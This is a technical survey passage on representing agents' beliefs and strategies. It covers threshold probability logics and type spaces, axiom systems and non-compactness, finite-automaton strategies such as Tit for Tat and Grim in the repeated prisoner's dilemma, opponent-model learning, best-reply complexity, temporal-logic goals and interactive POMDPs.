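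At $w_1$, the state of nature is the set of formulas that follow from $c$. Ann's type contains $B_{\text{Ann}}^{3/4}\,c$ and $\neg B_{\text{Ann}}^{4/5}\,c$, along with formulas about Bob's beliefs such as $B_{\text{Ann}}^{3/4}\,B_{\text{Bob}}^{1}\,c$. The same formulas about Ann are true at $w_2$, so she has the same type, $a_1$, at both worlds. A type is therefore the set of belief formulas that are true of the agent, and no longer a label to which an analyst attaches beliefs.

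The fourth step needs a truth value for every formula at every combination of a state and types, including combinations that no world in the original model contains. For instance, "not $c$" from $w_2$ can be combined with Bob's type from $w_1$, where he is certain of $c$. Bjorndahl and Halpern show that such combinations are always satisfiable. They make one copy of the model for each agent and add one new world with the required basic facts, where each agent's beliefs are about that agent's own copy. They also show that the state and types together determine the truth value of every other formula. The four worlds in the table therefore yield eight combinations. Every agent assigns the extra ones probability zero, but they are included because the language doesn't restrict which facts can occur with which beliefs about them.

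The result depends heavily on the first step. Suppose that the only basic proposition is "Bob has a name", which is true at all four worlds. Then "Ann gives it probability at least 3/4" is also true at all four, and every other formula in the language, including those about what Bob thinks of Ann's belief, is either true at all four or false at all four. The same four rows of probabilities therefore produce only one state of nature, one type for Ann and one for Bob. The rows still contain different probabilities, but without $c$ the language cannot express those differences.

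For the same reason, the translation merges any two worlds with the same description. Bjorndahl and Halpern contrast it with one that Galeazzi and Lorini published in 2016, which also goes in both directions. Galeazzi and Lorini proved the two kinds of model semantically equivalent, so any formula of their language that is true somewhere in a model of one kind is also true somewhere in a model of the other. But they worked with one fixed language and countable models, and their method turns duplicate worlds into duplicate types. Merging suits an analyst who regards types as beliefs, but one who wants a duplicate to stand for a different private signal has to name the signal in the language first.

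### How many thresholds are enough?

The fourth step sometimes leaves a choice of distributions. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that it leaves exactly one if the thresholds are dense, meaning that there is a threshold between any two different numbers from 0 to 1. The rational numbers are dense, and there are only countably many of them. If $t$ is Ann's type, the probability that she gives to $\varphi$ is

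$$\mu(\varphi) = \sup\{\, r : B_{\text{Ann}}^r\,\varphi \in t \,\},$$

the least number that is not below any threshold she meets. For $a_1$ and $c$, the formulas with thresholds 0.7, 0.74 and 0.749 are true and the one with 0.751 is false, and continuing in this way closes in on 3/4. No second distribution could fit. If it gave some formula a different probability, a threshold would lie between the two values, and Ann would meet that threshold under one distribution but not the other. The argument works equally well for irrational probabilities. And once the probability of every formula is fixed, so is that of every event in the space, because Bjorndahl and Halpern construct the events from the formulas.

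With sparse thresholds, several distributions can fit the same formulas. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, considers the thresholds 0, 1/2 and 1. The language then allows five opinions about a single proposition: probability 0, strictly between 0 and 1/2, exactly 1/2, strictly between 1/2 and 1, and probability 1. More generally, if the thresholds are the multiples of $1/q$, there are $2q + 1$ opinions, or 21 when the thresholds are tenths. Under Zhou's three thresholds, the formulas true of $a_1$ fit any probability of $c$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, and those true of $a_2$ fit any strictly between 0 and 1/2. The formulas true of $b_1$ still determine his belief exactly. He gives probability 1/2 to the statement that Ann gives $c$ probability at least 1/2, and applying the threshold 1/2 to this statement and to its negation is enough to determine that probability.

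A language this coarse may be enough to analyze one game but not another. In the single-round game with modified payoffs, Ann should cooperate if she gives Bob's cooperation a probability above 1/2, so the three thresholds determine what she should do unless she is indifferent. If her payoff from defecting against a cooperator rises from 2 to 2.5, she should cooperate if that probability is above 2/3, so knowing only that it is between 1/2 and 1 no longer determines what she should do.

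### Certainty as the only threshold

Bjorndahl and Halpern mention the extreme case in which the only threshold is 1. The language can then express only whether Ann is certain of something. Types $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy the same formulas in this language, however long.

To see why, pair $w_1$ with $w_3$ and $w_2$ with $w_4$. Paired worlds have the same basic facts and the same beliefs for Bob, and differ only in whether Ann is $a_1$ or $a_2$. Basic propositions therefore have the same truth value at paired worlds. If two formulas have this property, so do their negations and their conjunction. A formula about what Bob is certain of also has it, because his beliefs are the same at both worlds. A formula of the form $B_{\text{Ann}}^1\,\varphi$ is true at $w_1$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true at both $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two worlds to which $a_1$ gives positive probability. It is true at $w_3$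 exactly when $\varphi$ is true at both $w_3$ and $w_4$. These conditions are the same if $\varphi$ has the same truth value at paired worlds. Every formula is built from basic propositions by these steps, so no formula can separate the two types.

Ann is left with one type, which fits every probability of $c$ strictly between 0 and 1. This loses an important distinction, since $a_1$ cooperates and $a_2$ defects in the cooperative equilibrium of the single-round game. Adding any one threshold above 1/4 and no higher than 3/4 would separate the two types again, because $a_1$ would meet that threshold for $c$ and $a_2$ would not. Thresholds outside that range don't separate them, by the same argument as for the threshold 1.

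Heifetz and Mongin (2001), in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces*, point out that replacing each probability distribution with the set of worlds that the agent considers possible produces a Kripke structure, the standard model of knowledge and certainty in logic. A Kripke structure can express an assumption like "Ann is certain that Bob is rational" if a basic proposition states that Bob is rational, but it cannot be used to calculate expected utility.

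Even with thresholds, the language still cannot express knowledge. Zhou proves that no formula built from probability operators alone is equivalent to "Ann knows that $c$". Ann can be certain of something false, as Bob is in the four worlds omitted from the table, but nobody can know something false. An analyst who wants to distinguish knowledge from certainty has to add a knowledge operator.

### Partial theories and sets of probabilities

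For every formula $\varphi$ in the language, a description contains either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$. Real knowledge of another agent is rarely that complete. A partial theory is a satisfiable set of formulas that contains neither $\varphi$ nor $\neg\varphi$ for at least one formula $\varphi$. Suppose an analyst has worked out that Ann is either $a_1$ or $a_2$ but has no idea which. The analyst's theory includes "Ann gives $c$ probability at least 1/4", which is true of both types, but contains neither "Ann gives $c$ probability at least 1/2" nor its negation. It assigns no probabilities to the two types. Bob's type $b_1$ also considers both possible, but a type in a type space must assign them probabilities, and $b_1$ gives each probability 1/2. No ordinary type space has a type for a Bob who thinks that Ann might be either and has no view on how likely each is.

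At any world, and for any threshold $r$, "Bob gives $\varphi$ probability at least $r$" is either true or false, and with dense thresholds these truth values determine an exact probability. The threshold language therefore does not by itself model a Bob who has no exact probability for $\varphi$. One way to model such a Bob is to list the sentences he accepts and treat the list as his partial theory of Ann. The other is to give him a set of probability distributions instead of one.

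A partial theory made of threshold formulas about one agent picks out the set of distributions that satisfy all of them. For example, "Ann gives $c$ at least 1/2" picks out every distribution in which the probability of $c$ is at least 1/2. Such a set can mean either that Ann has an exact probability the analyst does not know, or that she has no exact probability. Different formulas are true in the two cases. If Ann has a single distribution, she must give at least 1/2 to $c$ or to its negation. Suppose instead that she has a set of distributions in which the probability of $c$ runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and that she counts as giving a formula at least $r$ only when every distribution in the set does. Then she gives at least 1/2 to neither $c$ nor its negation.

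*The logic of Knightian games* (2014) provides axioms for the second reading. Its models are type spaces in which each type has a set of distributions. Each set corresponds to a likelihood ordering of formulas that may be partial, so an agent can leave two formulas unranked relative to each other. Ahn's 2007 model of players who dislike ambiguity is similar. As *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* describes it, a player has a set of distributions at each level of belief.

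Leaving a question open can make it harder for Ann to choose an action. Suppose that in the single-round game her probabilities for Bob's cooperation range from 1/4 to 3/4. Her expected payoff is then between 3/4 and 9/4 if she cooperates, and between 5/4 and 7/4 if she defects. Neither action is better across the whole range, so she needs a further rule. If she picks the action with the better worst case, she will defect, although she would cooperate if her only probability were 3/4.

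The choice of language also determines which partial theories can be written briefly. Ann's original prior made Tit for Tat twice as likely as Grim. No single threshold formula expresses this comparison without also giving information about the probabilities themselves. Expressing the comparison alone takes an infinite list, with a clause such as "if Grim has at least 1/10, Tit for Tat has at least 2/10" for every rational number. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo developed a richer language that can state it in one formula, by comparing weighted sums of probabilities. Heifetz and Mongin preferred the simpler language because it requires agents to judge only how likely statements are, and not sums of such judgements. When thresholds are dense, the richer language helps only with partial theories, because complete descriptions already fix every probability.

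### Axioms for probabilistic belief

A language also allows proofs about beliefs. An axiom system is sound if every formula that it proves is true at every state of every type space, and complete if it proves every formula of that kind. Aumann proposed a system for the threshold language in 1995. In plain words, its main principles are:

- every statement has probability at least 0, and a logical truth has probability 1;
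- if $r + s$ is more than 1, an agent can't give $\varphi$ at least $r$ and $\neg\varphi$ at least $s$;
- if an agent gives "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" at least $r$ and "$\varphi$ and not $\psi$" at least $s$, she gives $\varphi$ at least $r + s$, and the same holds with "less than" in place of "at least";
- logically equivalent formulas have the same probability.

These principles are all sound, but Heifetz and Mongin showed that they are not complete. If Ann gives "Bob cooperates and it rains" at most 1/4 and "Bob cooperates and it doesn't rain" at most 1/4, she must give "Bob cooperates" at most 1/2. This is true in every type space, but it cannot be derived from Aumann's principles. Heifetz and Mongin showed this with a model that uses infinitely small probabilities, in which the principles hold but the conclusion fails. Aumann left the system out of the published 1999 version of his notes,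 where he wrote that he had not succeeded in finding a deductive logic for probabilistic beliefs.

Heifetz and Mongin filled the gap with a further rule. If logic guarantees that two lists of statements always contain the same number of true statements, the probabilities on each list must have the same total. For any $p$ and $q$, this holds when one list contains "$p$ or $q$" and "$p$ and $q$", and the other contains $p$ and $q$ separately. Let $p$ be that Bob is a conditional cooperator, and $q$ that he expects Ann to cooperate. If Ann gives "$p$ or $q$" a probability of at least 0.9 and "$p$ and $q$" at least 0.3, her probabilities for $p$ and $q$ must total at least 1.2. If she also gives $q$ at most 0.5, she must give $p$ at least 0.7. The rule allows every inference of this form, for lists of any finite length.

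Heifetz and Mongin's rule looks cumbersome, but it has a counterpart in an older problem. In 1951, Bruno de Finetti asked whether some simple conditions on judgements of the form "this is at least as likely as that" guarantee that a probability distribution fits them. Kraft and colleagues found a counterexample in 1959, and the condition they added to guarantee a fit is close to Heifetz and Mongin's rule. When Heifetz and Mongin wrote, it was an open question whether a simpler complete system exists.

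Zhou proves completeness with a rule that is easier to state than Heifetz and Mongin's. If an assumption implies, for every $s$ below $r$, that Ann assigns $\varphi$ probability at least $s$, then it implies that she assigns $\varphi$ probability at least $r$. This rule has infinitely many premises, so nobody could write out in full a proof that uses it, whereas proofs that use Heifetz and Mongin's rule are finite.

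Two more axioms make the agents in both systems certain of their own beliefs. If Ann gives $\varphi$ probability at least $r$, she is certain that she does, and if she does not, she is certain that she does not. For a single agent, these axioms make higher-order beliefs redundant. With one proposition and the thresholds 0, 1/2 and 1, Zhou counts ten descriptions, since each of the five opinions can be held whether the proposition is true or false. Adding Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs, to any depth, leaves the number at ten. With two agents there are as many descriptions as real numbers, even with finitely many thresholds and basic propositions. This is because Ann's opinion does not determine what Bob thinks of it, so each further level adds possibilities.

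### Theories that fail only at infinity

Most familiar logics are compact, which means that an infinite set of formulas is satisfiable whenever every finite part of it is. The threshold language is not compact. In Heifetz and Mongin's example, applied to Ann and $c$, she gives $c$ a probability of at least 0.4, at least 0.49, at least 0.499 and so on, but less than 0.5. Any finite part of this theory is satisfiable. If its highest threshold is 0.499, for example, a probability of 0.4995 satisfies it. But no real number is at least as great as every number in the sequence and still below 0.5, so the whole theory is unsatisfiable. An analyst who learned Ann's answers one at a time would still never find a contradiction among them.

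According to Zhou, using only finitely many thresholds does not restore compactness. Basic propositions can be used to express bounds that the missing thresholds would have expressed. With just the thresholds 1/2 and 1, one can state that two exclusive events are equally likely by naming a third event whose probability, added to that of either one, is exactly 1/2. One can therefore state that an event is one of a thousand exclusive and equally likely events, so that its probability is at most 1/1000. With an unlimited supply of propositions, a theory can again require the probability of $c$ to be below 1/2 but arbitrarily close to it, which no number satisfies.

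A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so it can't derive a contradiction from Ann's infinite list of answers. Heifetz and Mongin's system is therefore only weakly complete, meaning that it proves every formula that is true in all type spaces but not everything that follows from an infinite set of assumptions. Meier's *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* achieves strong completeness by allowing infinitely long formulas and rules with infinitely many premises.

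It also affects the definition of a type. Logicians often build worlds out of maximal consistent sets, where a set is consistent if no contradiction is provable from it. If proofs are finite, Ann's impossible list would count as consistent and become part of a world at which she has no probability for $c$. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore require descriptions to be satisfiable. They can then use the set of all descriptions to build a universal space, into which every other type space maps.

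### Logical omniscience

In all of these systems, logically equivalent formulas have the same probability, and a formula is never more probable than one it implies. Ann is therefore logically omniscient. Type spaces share this assumption, but it is harder to see there. They assign probabilities to sets of states, and equivalent sentences are true in the same set of states, so there is no way to represent whether Ann noticed the equivalence. In a language the sentences are still distinct, so an analyst can ask what she thinks of each.

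Piermont and Zuazo-Garin use this to model people who miss implications. They start from the probability that a person gives each sentence, and look for a set of states, a rule that assigns each sentence the states in which the person takes it to be true, and a measure of how likely each set of states is. In one of their examples, an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983, subjects read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism, and 85% of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Suppose that a subject gives the first sentence probability 1/2 and the second 1/4. Two different models reproduce these numbers exactly. In one, the likelihoods are ordinary probabilities, but there is a state in which she takes the longer sentence to be true and the shorter one to be false.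 In the other, she interprets both sentences correctly, but her likelihoods are not probabilities, because a set of states has a lower likelihood than one of its subsets.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, for a large class of behaviour, faulty logic alone can explain whatever faulty probability alone can explain, and vice versa. So we often can't tell from the data which kind of mistake a person made. We can still tell which implication she missed, because she would rather bet on the longer sentence than on the shorter one.

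Another of their examples concerns other players' behaviour. In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014), a subject and two computers voted on whether a ball that only the computers could see was red or blue, and the subject won money if the majority was right. Subjects knew the computers' rule, which was to vote red if the ball was red, and blue with some fixed probability if it was blue. A subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue, so voting blue is never worse than voting red and sometimes better. Yet even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects failed to vote strategically. They had a complete description of how the computers would vote but did not work out what it implied for their own vote.

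Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that such a subject can be represented as reasoning perfectly logically from a smaller theory, which leaves out the link between casting the deciding vote and the ball being blue. Under slightly stronger assumptions about her rationality, the sentences to which she gives probability 1 identify the part of the theory she understands. This works for a subject who overlooks a particular fact about the game, but not for an Ann who has accepted every line of Bob's program and hasn't yet worked out its output, because the output follows from what she already accepts. Representing her requires giving up either the usual rules for "and" and "not" or the usual rules of probability. Either choice also means giving up the axioms that made descriptions equivalent to types.

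## Strategies as finite automata, goals as temporal formulas

Nobody could write out one of Ann's descriptions in full, because it contains infinitely many formulas. A strategy automaton gives Bob's move after each of infinitely many possible histories, yet it fits in a table with a few rows. A computer can run two such tables against each other, work out the best reply to one of them, or search for a table that fits Bob's past moves. This makes automata very well suited to predicting behaviour, but the table doesn't explain why Bob acts as he does.

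### Three machines

Rubinstein uses a kind of automaton called a Moore machine. In his notation, it has a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q^0$, an output function $\lambda$ that determines each move and a transition function $\mu$ that determines the next state.

Ann's prior covers three machines for Bob:

| Machine | State | Bob's move | Next state if Ann cooperates | Next state if Ann defects |
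|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | $t_C$ (start) | cooperate | $t_C$ | $t_D$ |
| | $t_D$ | defect | $t_C$ | $t_D$ |
| Grim | $g_C$ (start) | cooperate | $g_C$ | $g_D$ |
| | $g_D$ | defect | $g_D$ | $g_D$ |
| Always Defect | $x_D$ (start) | defect | $x_D$ | $x_D$ |

Apart from state names, Tit for Tat and Grim differ only in the cell that gives the next state when Ann cooperates while Bob is defecting.

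There are also few small machines. A machine that needs two states must make a different move in each and must be able to reach the second. There are 2 ways to assign the moves and 12 ways to arrange the transitions, which gives 24 strategies. Always Cooperate and Always Defect need only one state, so 26 strategies need at most two. Ann could spread her prior over all 26, whereas a prior over every complete plan for three rounds would need more than two million probabilities.

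Two machines playing each other have only finitely many pairs of states, so some pair must eventually recur, and from then on play repeats the same cycle. Tit for Tat and Grim together have four pairs of states, so their play must start repeating within four rounds. We can therefore evaluate an infinite game between machines with a finite calculation.

Some strategies cannot be carried out by any finite machine. Suppose Bob cooperates whenever Ann has cooperated at least as often as she has defected. A machine that follows this rule needs a separate state for every possible surplus of defections, because each surplus takes a different number of cooperations to clear. For any fixed number of rounds, a large enough machine will work, but the number of states it needs grows with the number of rounds.

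Rubinstein considers the restriction to finite machines quite weak by itself. If mixing the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in rational proportions gives each player a higher average payoff than mutual defection, then some pair of machines produces those average payoffs, and neither player can gain by switching, even to a strategy that no finite machine could carry out. The machines follow a fixed schedule of moves and defect forever if the other player departs from it. So finite memory barely narrows the range of equilibrium payoffs, but if Ann considers only finite machines, she still gives the counting Bob probability zero.

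### What a test costs

If Bob cooperates in the first round, Ann rules out Always Defect and, as before, assigns probability 2/3 to Tit for Tat and 1/3 to Grim. Another thousand rounds of mutual cooperation would not change these probabilities.

To tell them apart, Ann must defect and then cooperate. Suppose she does this after the first round and values each round's payoff at 0.9 times the payoff of the round before it, so that her discount factor is 0.9. Counting from the round of her defection, the test runs as follows:

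| Round of the test | Ann's move | Ann's payoff if Bob is Tit for Tat | Ann's payoff if Bob is Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | cooperate with Tit for Tat, defect against Grim | 3 | 1 |

Bob defects in the second round under either strategy. His move in the third round gives Ann the answer, but she has already had to choose her own move for that round. Cooperating throughout would be worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 against either machine. The test is worth

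$$5 + 0 + 0.9^2 \times 30 = 29.3 \quad \text{against Tit for Tat,}$$

$$5 + 0 + 0 + 0.9^3 \times 10 = 12.29 \quad \text{against Grim.}$$

She loses 0.7 in one case and 17.7 in the other, so her expected loss is 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 17.7, or about 6.4.

Learning which machine she faces does not help Ann, because at this discount factor permanent cooperation is a best reply to both. It would matter if she were less patient. With a discount factor of 0.6, her best reply to Tit for Tat is to alternate between defection and cooperation, which is worth about 7.8, compared with 7.5 for cooperating, while her best reply to Grim is still to cooperate. Even then, she should risk defecting only if she gives Tit for Tat a probability above about 0.84.

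Ann has much more reason to test Bob if he might be Always Cooperate. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, compare Always Cooperate with Grim. Once Ann has defected, she does best to keep defecting against either. With the discount factor back at 0.9, defecting throughout is worth 50 against Always Cooperate and 14 against Grim, while cooperating throughout is worth 30 against either. She should therefore defect if she gives Always Cooperate a probability above 4/9. But if Bob is Grim, she cannot restore cooperation after testing him. Chakraborty and Stone conclude that no learner can be sure of playing optimally against both without some way to restart the game.

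They point out that restarts are sometimes available in practice. An auctioneer who sells one item after another to a pool of bidders cannot cancel past bids, but each sale starts afresh. If the bidders come from the same population and use similar strategies, the auctioneer can use what one sale teaches in the next.

### Learning a machine from play

Ann might not have a short list of candidates. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes agents that learn elements of another agent's automaton, such as its states and transitions, during play. Carmel and Markovitch's *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996) presents one algorithm that infers an automaton from the opponent's observed responses and another that finds an optimal strategy against it.

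However, many machines fit the same observations. Of the 26 strategies with at most two states, five have Bob cooperate for as long as Ann does. These are Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat, Grim, a strategy that punishes each defection for exactly one round, and one that, after Ann defects, keeps defecting until she defects again. A learner that prefers the smallest machine consistent with the evidence would choose Always Cooperate, which has one state. It would then start defecting, expecting to get 5 in every round. Against Grim it would get 5 once and at most 1 in each later round. Preferring the smallest machine is dangerous here because the evidence doesn't show how Bob responds to defection.

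Carmel and Markovitch responded by making exploration part of the choice of moves. Their *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) reports that, in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a model-based learner outperformed both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, and that exploration could significantly improve the model-based learner's performance. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) later replaced the single model of the opponent with a probability distribution over several, much like Ann's prior. Their agent values each action both for its long-run contribution to expected payoff and for what it reveals about the opponent. In their experiments, this did better than other ways of exploring. If Grim is among the models it considers, such an agent can foresee that defecting to test the opponent might provoke permanent defection, and can choose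 not to test.

Chakraborty and Stone assume that the opponent's next move depends only on the last $k$ rounds, so the learner can record how the opponent responds to each recent history instead of inferring hidden states. Where it has no data, the learner assumes that the opponent will make the move that is best for the learner. This optimism leads it to explore untried histories. They prove that the learner either keeps learning or settles on the best policy for the part of the opponent's strategy that it has learned. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the same optimism encourages it to try defecting, and once it has done so, its best available policy against Grim is to defect forever.

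Remembering recent rounds is different from tracking a machine's state. The prisoner's dilemma has $4^k$ possible histories of length $k$, which is more than a million when $k$ is 10. Yet for some very small machines, no fixed $k$ is enough to predict what they will do. Suppose Bob forgives Ann's first defection and punishes the second forever, a strategy that needs only three states. If Ann defects once early on and then cooperates for a long time, the recent history looks the same as if she had never defected, so it doesn't show whether Bob will punish her next defection. Chakraborty and Stone class Grim among the opponents that depend on the entire history. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, if Bob plays Grim without mistakes, the last round is enough to predict his next move, because his own defection shows that he has begun to punish.

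### What a best reply costs to compute

If Ann knows Bob's machine, she has an ordinary decision problem in which the situation is simply the machine's current state. Write $V(q)$ for the most she can expect from now on when Bob's machine is in state $q$. Against Tit for Tat,

$$V(t_C) = \max\{3 + 0.9\,V(t_C),\; 5 + 0.9\,V(t_D)\},$$

$$V(t_D) = \max\{0 + 0.9\,V(t_C),\; 1 + 0.9\,V(t_D)\}.$$

The first option in each line is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is $V(t_C) = 30$ and $V(t_D) = 27$, and cooperation is better in both states. Each additional state in the machine adds one equation.

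Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, shows that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The task becomes difficult when the number of players can grow, because a player's situation depends on the state of every opponent's machine. If Ann faces 20 opponents, each with a two-state machine, there are $2^{20}$ combinations of states, or about a million.

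Uncertainty about a single opponent can cause similar trouble. If Bob might be using any of 20 machines, Ann has to track the state each one would be in. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proves that neither finding a best reply to a mixture of machines nor checking whether a given machine is a best reply is a polynomial problem. Both become polynomial if the number of machines with positive probability is known in advance, for example because Bob can only use machines of a certain size. This remains true if the players are also uncertain about which game they are playing. Ann's three-machine prior is therefore easy to work with, but she can't expect the calculation to stay manageable if she keeps adding machines.

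The player doing this calculation may also need to be more than a finite automaton. Nachbar and Zame explain in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best reply that is itself an automaton, but there may be no method an automaton could use to find such replies. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always find one. An analyst who models both players as finite automata can therefore describe a good reply without explaining how a player would find it.

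### Why keep a state that is never used?

When Ann always cooperates with Grim, she relies on a state, $g_D$, that Bob's machine never enters. In Rubinstein's model, states are burdensome to maintain. Players care first about their average payoff, but between machines that earn the same average they prefer the one with fewer states. If Bob expects Ann to cooperate forever, he can drop $g_D$ without lowering his average payoff. This turns his machine into Always Cooperate, so Ann should start defecting. Two Tit for Tat machines have the same problem, because neither ever uses its defecting state.

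Rubinstein goes further and requires that neither player want to change machines at any stage of the game. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects, permanent cooperation is then impossible. The players either defect forever or settle into a cycle in which they take turns exploiting each other. If the turns are equal, each averages 1 instead of 2. In this model, a machine can include a threat only if the threat uses states that the machine also uses in normal play.

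Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, study the less demanding case in which the players choose their machines once, at the start. For symmetric games with two actions, they show that equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. Payoffs on the main diagonal, which contains mutual cooperation, are always attainable. Rubinstein's earlier paper shows that a punishment state can survive in this setting if both machines pass through their punishment states at the beginning, before settling into a repeating cycle. Neither player can leave the state out, although both would prefer to discard it after the first round.

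These results depend on how one measures a strategy's complexity. Rubinstein calls his own measure fairly naive because it counts states but not how complicated the transitions are. He also leaves out the effort of finding the best rule. Still, the model raises a reasonable doubt about Ann's prior. If Bob would gain by dropping his ability to punish, she needs a reason to believe that he has kept it, and the table for Grim does not contain one.

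### Goals as temporal formulas

One way to give a reason is to describe in temporal logic how Bob wants the whole game to go. Let $a$ mean that Ann cooperates in the current round and $b$ that Bob does. The formula $\bigcirc\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in the next round, $\Box\varphi$ that it is true from now on, and $\Diamond\varphi$ that it is true now or at some later time. For example, $\Box\Diamond b$ means that Bob never stops cooperating for good.

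In an iterated Boolean game, each player controls some propositions and chooses in every round which of them to make true. Ann controls $a$ and Bob controls $b$. Each player's goal is a temporal formula that the resulting infinite sequence may or may not satisfy. Finite machines suit such games because the play of two machines eventually repeats, so a computer can check whether it satisfies a formula by examining the opening rounds and one cycle.

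The same language can describe strategies completely:

- Tit for Tat: $b \wedge \Box(a \leftrightarrow \bigcirc b)$
- Grim: $b \wedge \Box((a \wedge b) \leftrightarrow \bigcirc b)$
- Always Defect: $\Box\neg b$

The formula for Tit for Tat means that Bob cooperates now and, from then on, cooperates in the next round exactly when Ann cooperates in this one. Under Grim, Bob also starts by cooperating, but he cooperates in the next round exactly when both he and Ann cooperate in this one. The two rules prescribe different moves only after a round in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects ($a$ is true and $b$ is false). Ann's test, which lowers her payoff, creates this situation.

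A goal usually leaves more strategies open. Suppose Bob's only goal is to answer every defection by Ann with a defection in the next round, or $\Box(\neg a \rightarrow \bigcirc\neg b)$. Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Defect all guarantee this whatever Ann does, so learning Bob's goal would not change her prior. Of the 26 strategies with at most two states, seven guarantee it. Inferring Bob's goal from his strategy is no easier. Tit for Tat also guarantees $\Box(a \rightarrow \bigcirc b)$, which requires Bob to reward every cooperation. If Bob follows Tit for Tat, he may care about punishing, about rewarding, or about both, and Ann could not tell which from his moves in this game.

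Knowing both players' goals may not be enough to predict their strategies either. Suppose Ann's goal is $\Box\Diamond b$ and Bob's is $\Box\Diamond a$, so each wants the other to cooperate infinitely often. If both use Tit for Tat, both achieve their goals. If both use Always Defect, both fail, and neither can succeed by changing only their own strategy. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria, and Ann still needs a belief about which one Bob expects.

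Temporal goals also leave out quantities. With the goal $\Box\Diamond b$, Ann is satisfied even if Bob cooperates only once in every million rounds. She has no use for a discount factor, and nothing in her preferences corresponds to the 6.4 that she would give up to test Bob. An analyst could give her a ranked list of goals, but numerical payoffs seem more natural for a choice that depends on how much of one thing she would trade for another.

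Adding knowledge to temporal logic makes it possible to state what Ann knows about Bob's strategy. Most earlier logics of strategies and knowledge could not do this, because they used strategies to generate the course of play without recording them in it. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make each agent's strategy part of the state of the system, alongside the information available to the agent. In their logic, the formula

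$$\exists x\,\big(e_{\sigma(\text{Bob})}(x) \wedge K_{\text{Ann}}\,e_{\sigma(\text{Bob})}(x)\big)$$

means that Ann knows which strategy Bob is using. Here $x$ stands for a state of the system, $e_{\sigma(\text{Bob})}(x)$ means that Bob's strategy is the same now as in $x$, and $K_{\text{Ann}}$ means that Ann knows what follows. If Bob could be Tit for Tat or Grim, the formula stays false through any amount of mutual cooperation.

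Huang and van der Meyden also distinguish what an agent knows from what it can deduce by taking its own strategy into account. Suppose Ann knows that Bob is playing either Tit for Tat or Grim, and she has committed to always cooperating. She can deduce that Bob will always cooperate too, even though she doesn't know which of the two strategies he is playing. She couldn't deduce this without considering her own strategy, because in some possible futures she defects and Bob defects in response.

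Huang and van der Meyden concentrate on agents whose knowledge depends only on their current observations. If Ann could see only the latest moves, she would lose what she learned from a successful test of Tit for Tat as soon as cooperation resumed. They choose this kind of knowledge partly to keep computation manageable. In the worst case, checking the richest version of their logic takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but polynomial memory is enough for several restricted versions.

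*Representing Strategies* (Duijf and Broersen, 2016) describes strategies by rules that link a condition to an effect, which can concern the whole future. Grim could contain the rule "if Ann has defected, see to it that Bob never cooperates again". Such rules are closer than a transition table to how people explain their plans, and they can express what a plan is supposed to achieve. But in this logic, what an agent knows depends on the history so far and not on the strategies in use. Duijf and Broersen note the odd consequence that an agent does not know what he is doing. Huang and van der Meyden's version is therefore more useful for questions about Ann's knowledge of Bob's strategy.

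### Models with beliefs and preferences

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that cannot see the state of its environment directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation and chooses actions for their long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the unknown state also includes a model of another agent. That model can be a finite automaton or a description of the beliefs and goals behind the other agent's actions.

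Such a model of Bob can be finite-state or intentional. A finite-state model is a machine like those above. An intentional model contains Bob's preferences, his beliefs, and what he can do and observe, and it predicts his actions by computing what would be best for him. His beliefs may include models of Ann, which may in turn include models of him, so practical versions limit the depth of nesting. At the bottom level, Bob has no model of Ann's reasoning, and at each higher level an agent considers only models from lower levels.

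Intentional models are particularly helpful when the game changes. Suppose Bob wants the highest payoff for himself and is certain that Ann will always cooperate. If the payoff for defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, he should stop defecting. An intentional model predicts this change, but a machine model that represents him as Always Defect does not, because payoffs are not among its inputs.

This extra information makes updating take more work. After each round, Ann has to calculate the best action for every Bob she considers possible, compare it with what she saw, and then revise each Bob's beliefs given what he would have observed. With a finite-state model, she looks up the move in the table, adjusts the probability and advances the machine one step.

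Observation in these models can also be unreliable. Suppose Ann sees Bob's move correctly 90% of the time and thinks she sees him cooperate in the first round. She can no longer rule out Always Defect. Multiplying each machine's prior probability by the chance that she would see it cooperate gives weights of 0.45 for Tit for Tat, 0.225 for Grim and 0.025 for Always Defect, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. If Bob sometimes misreads her moves as well, she may learn which machine he is without ever defecting, because a mistaken belief that she has defected makes Tit for Tat retaliate briefly but makes Grim retaliate forever.

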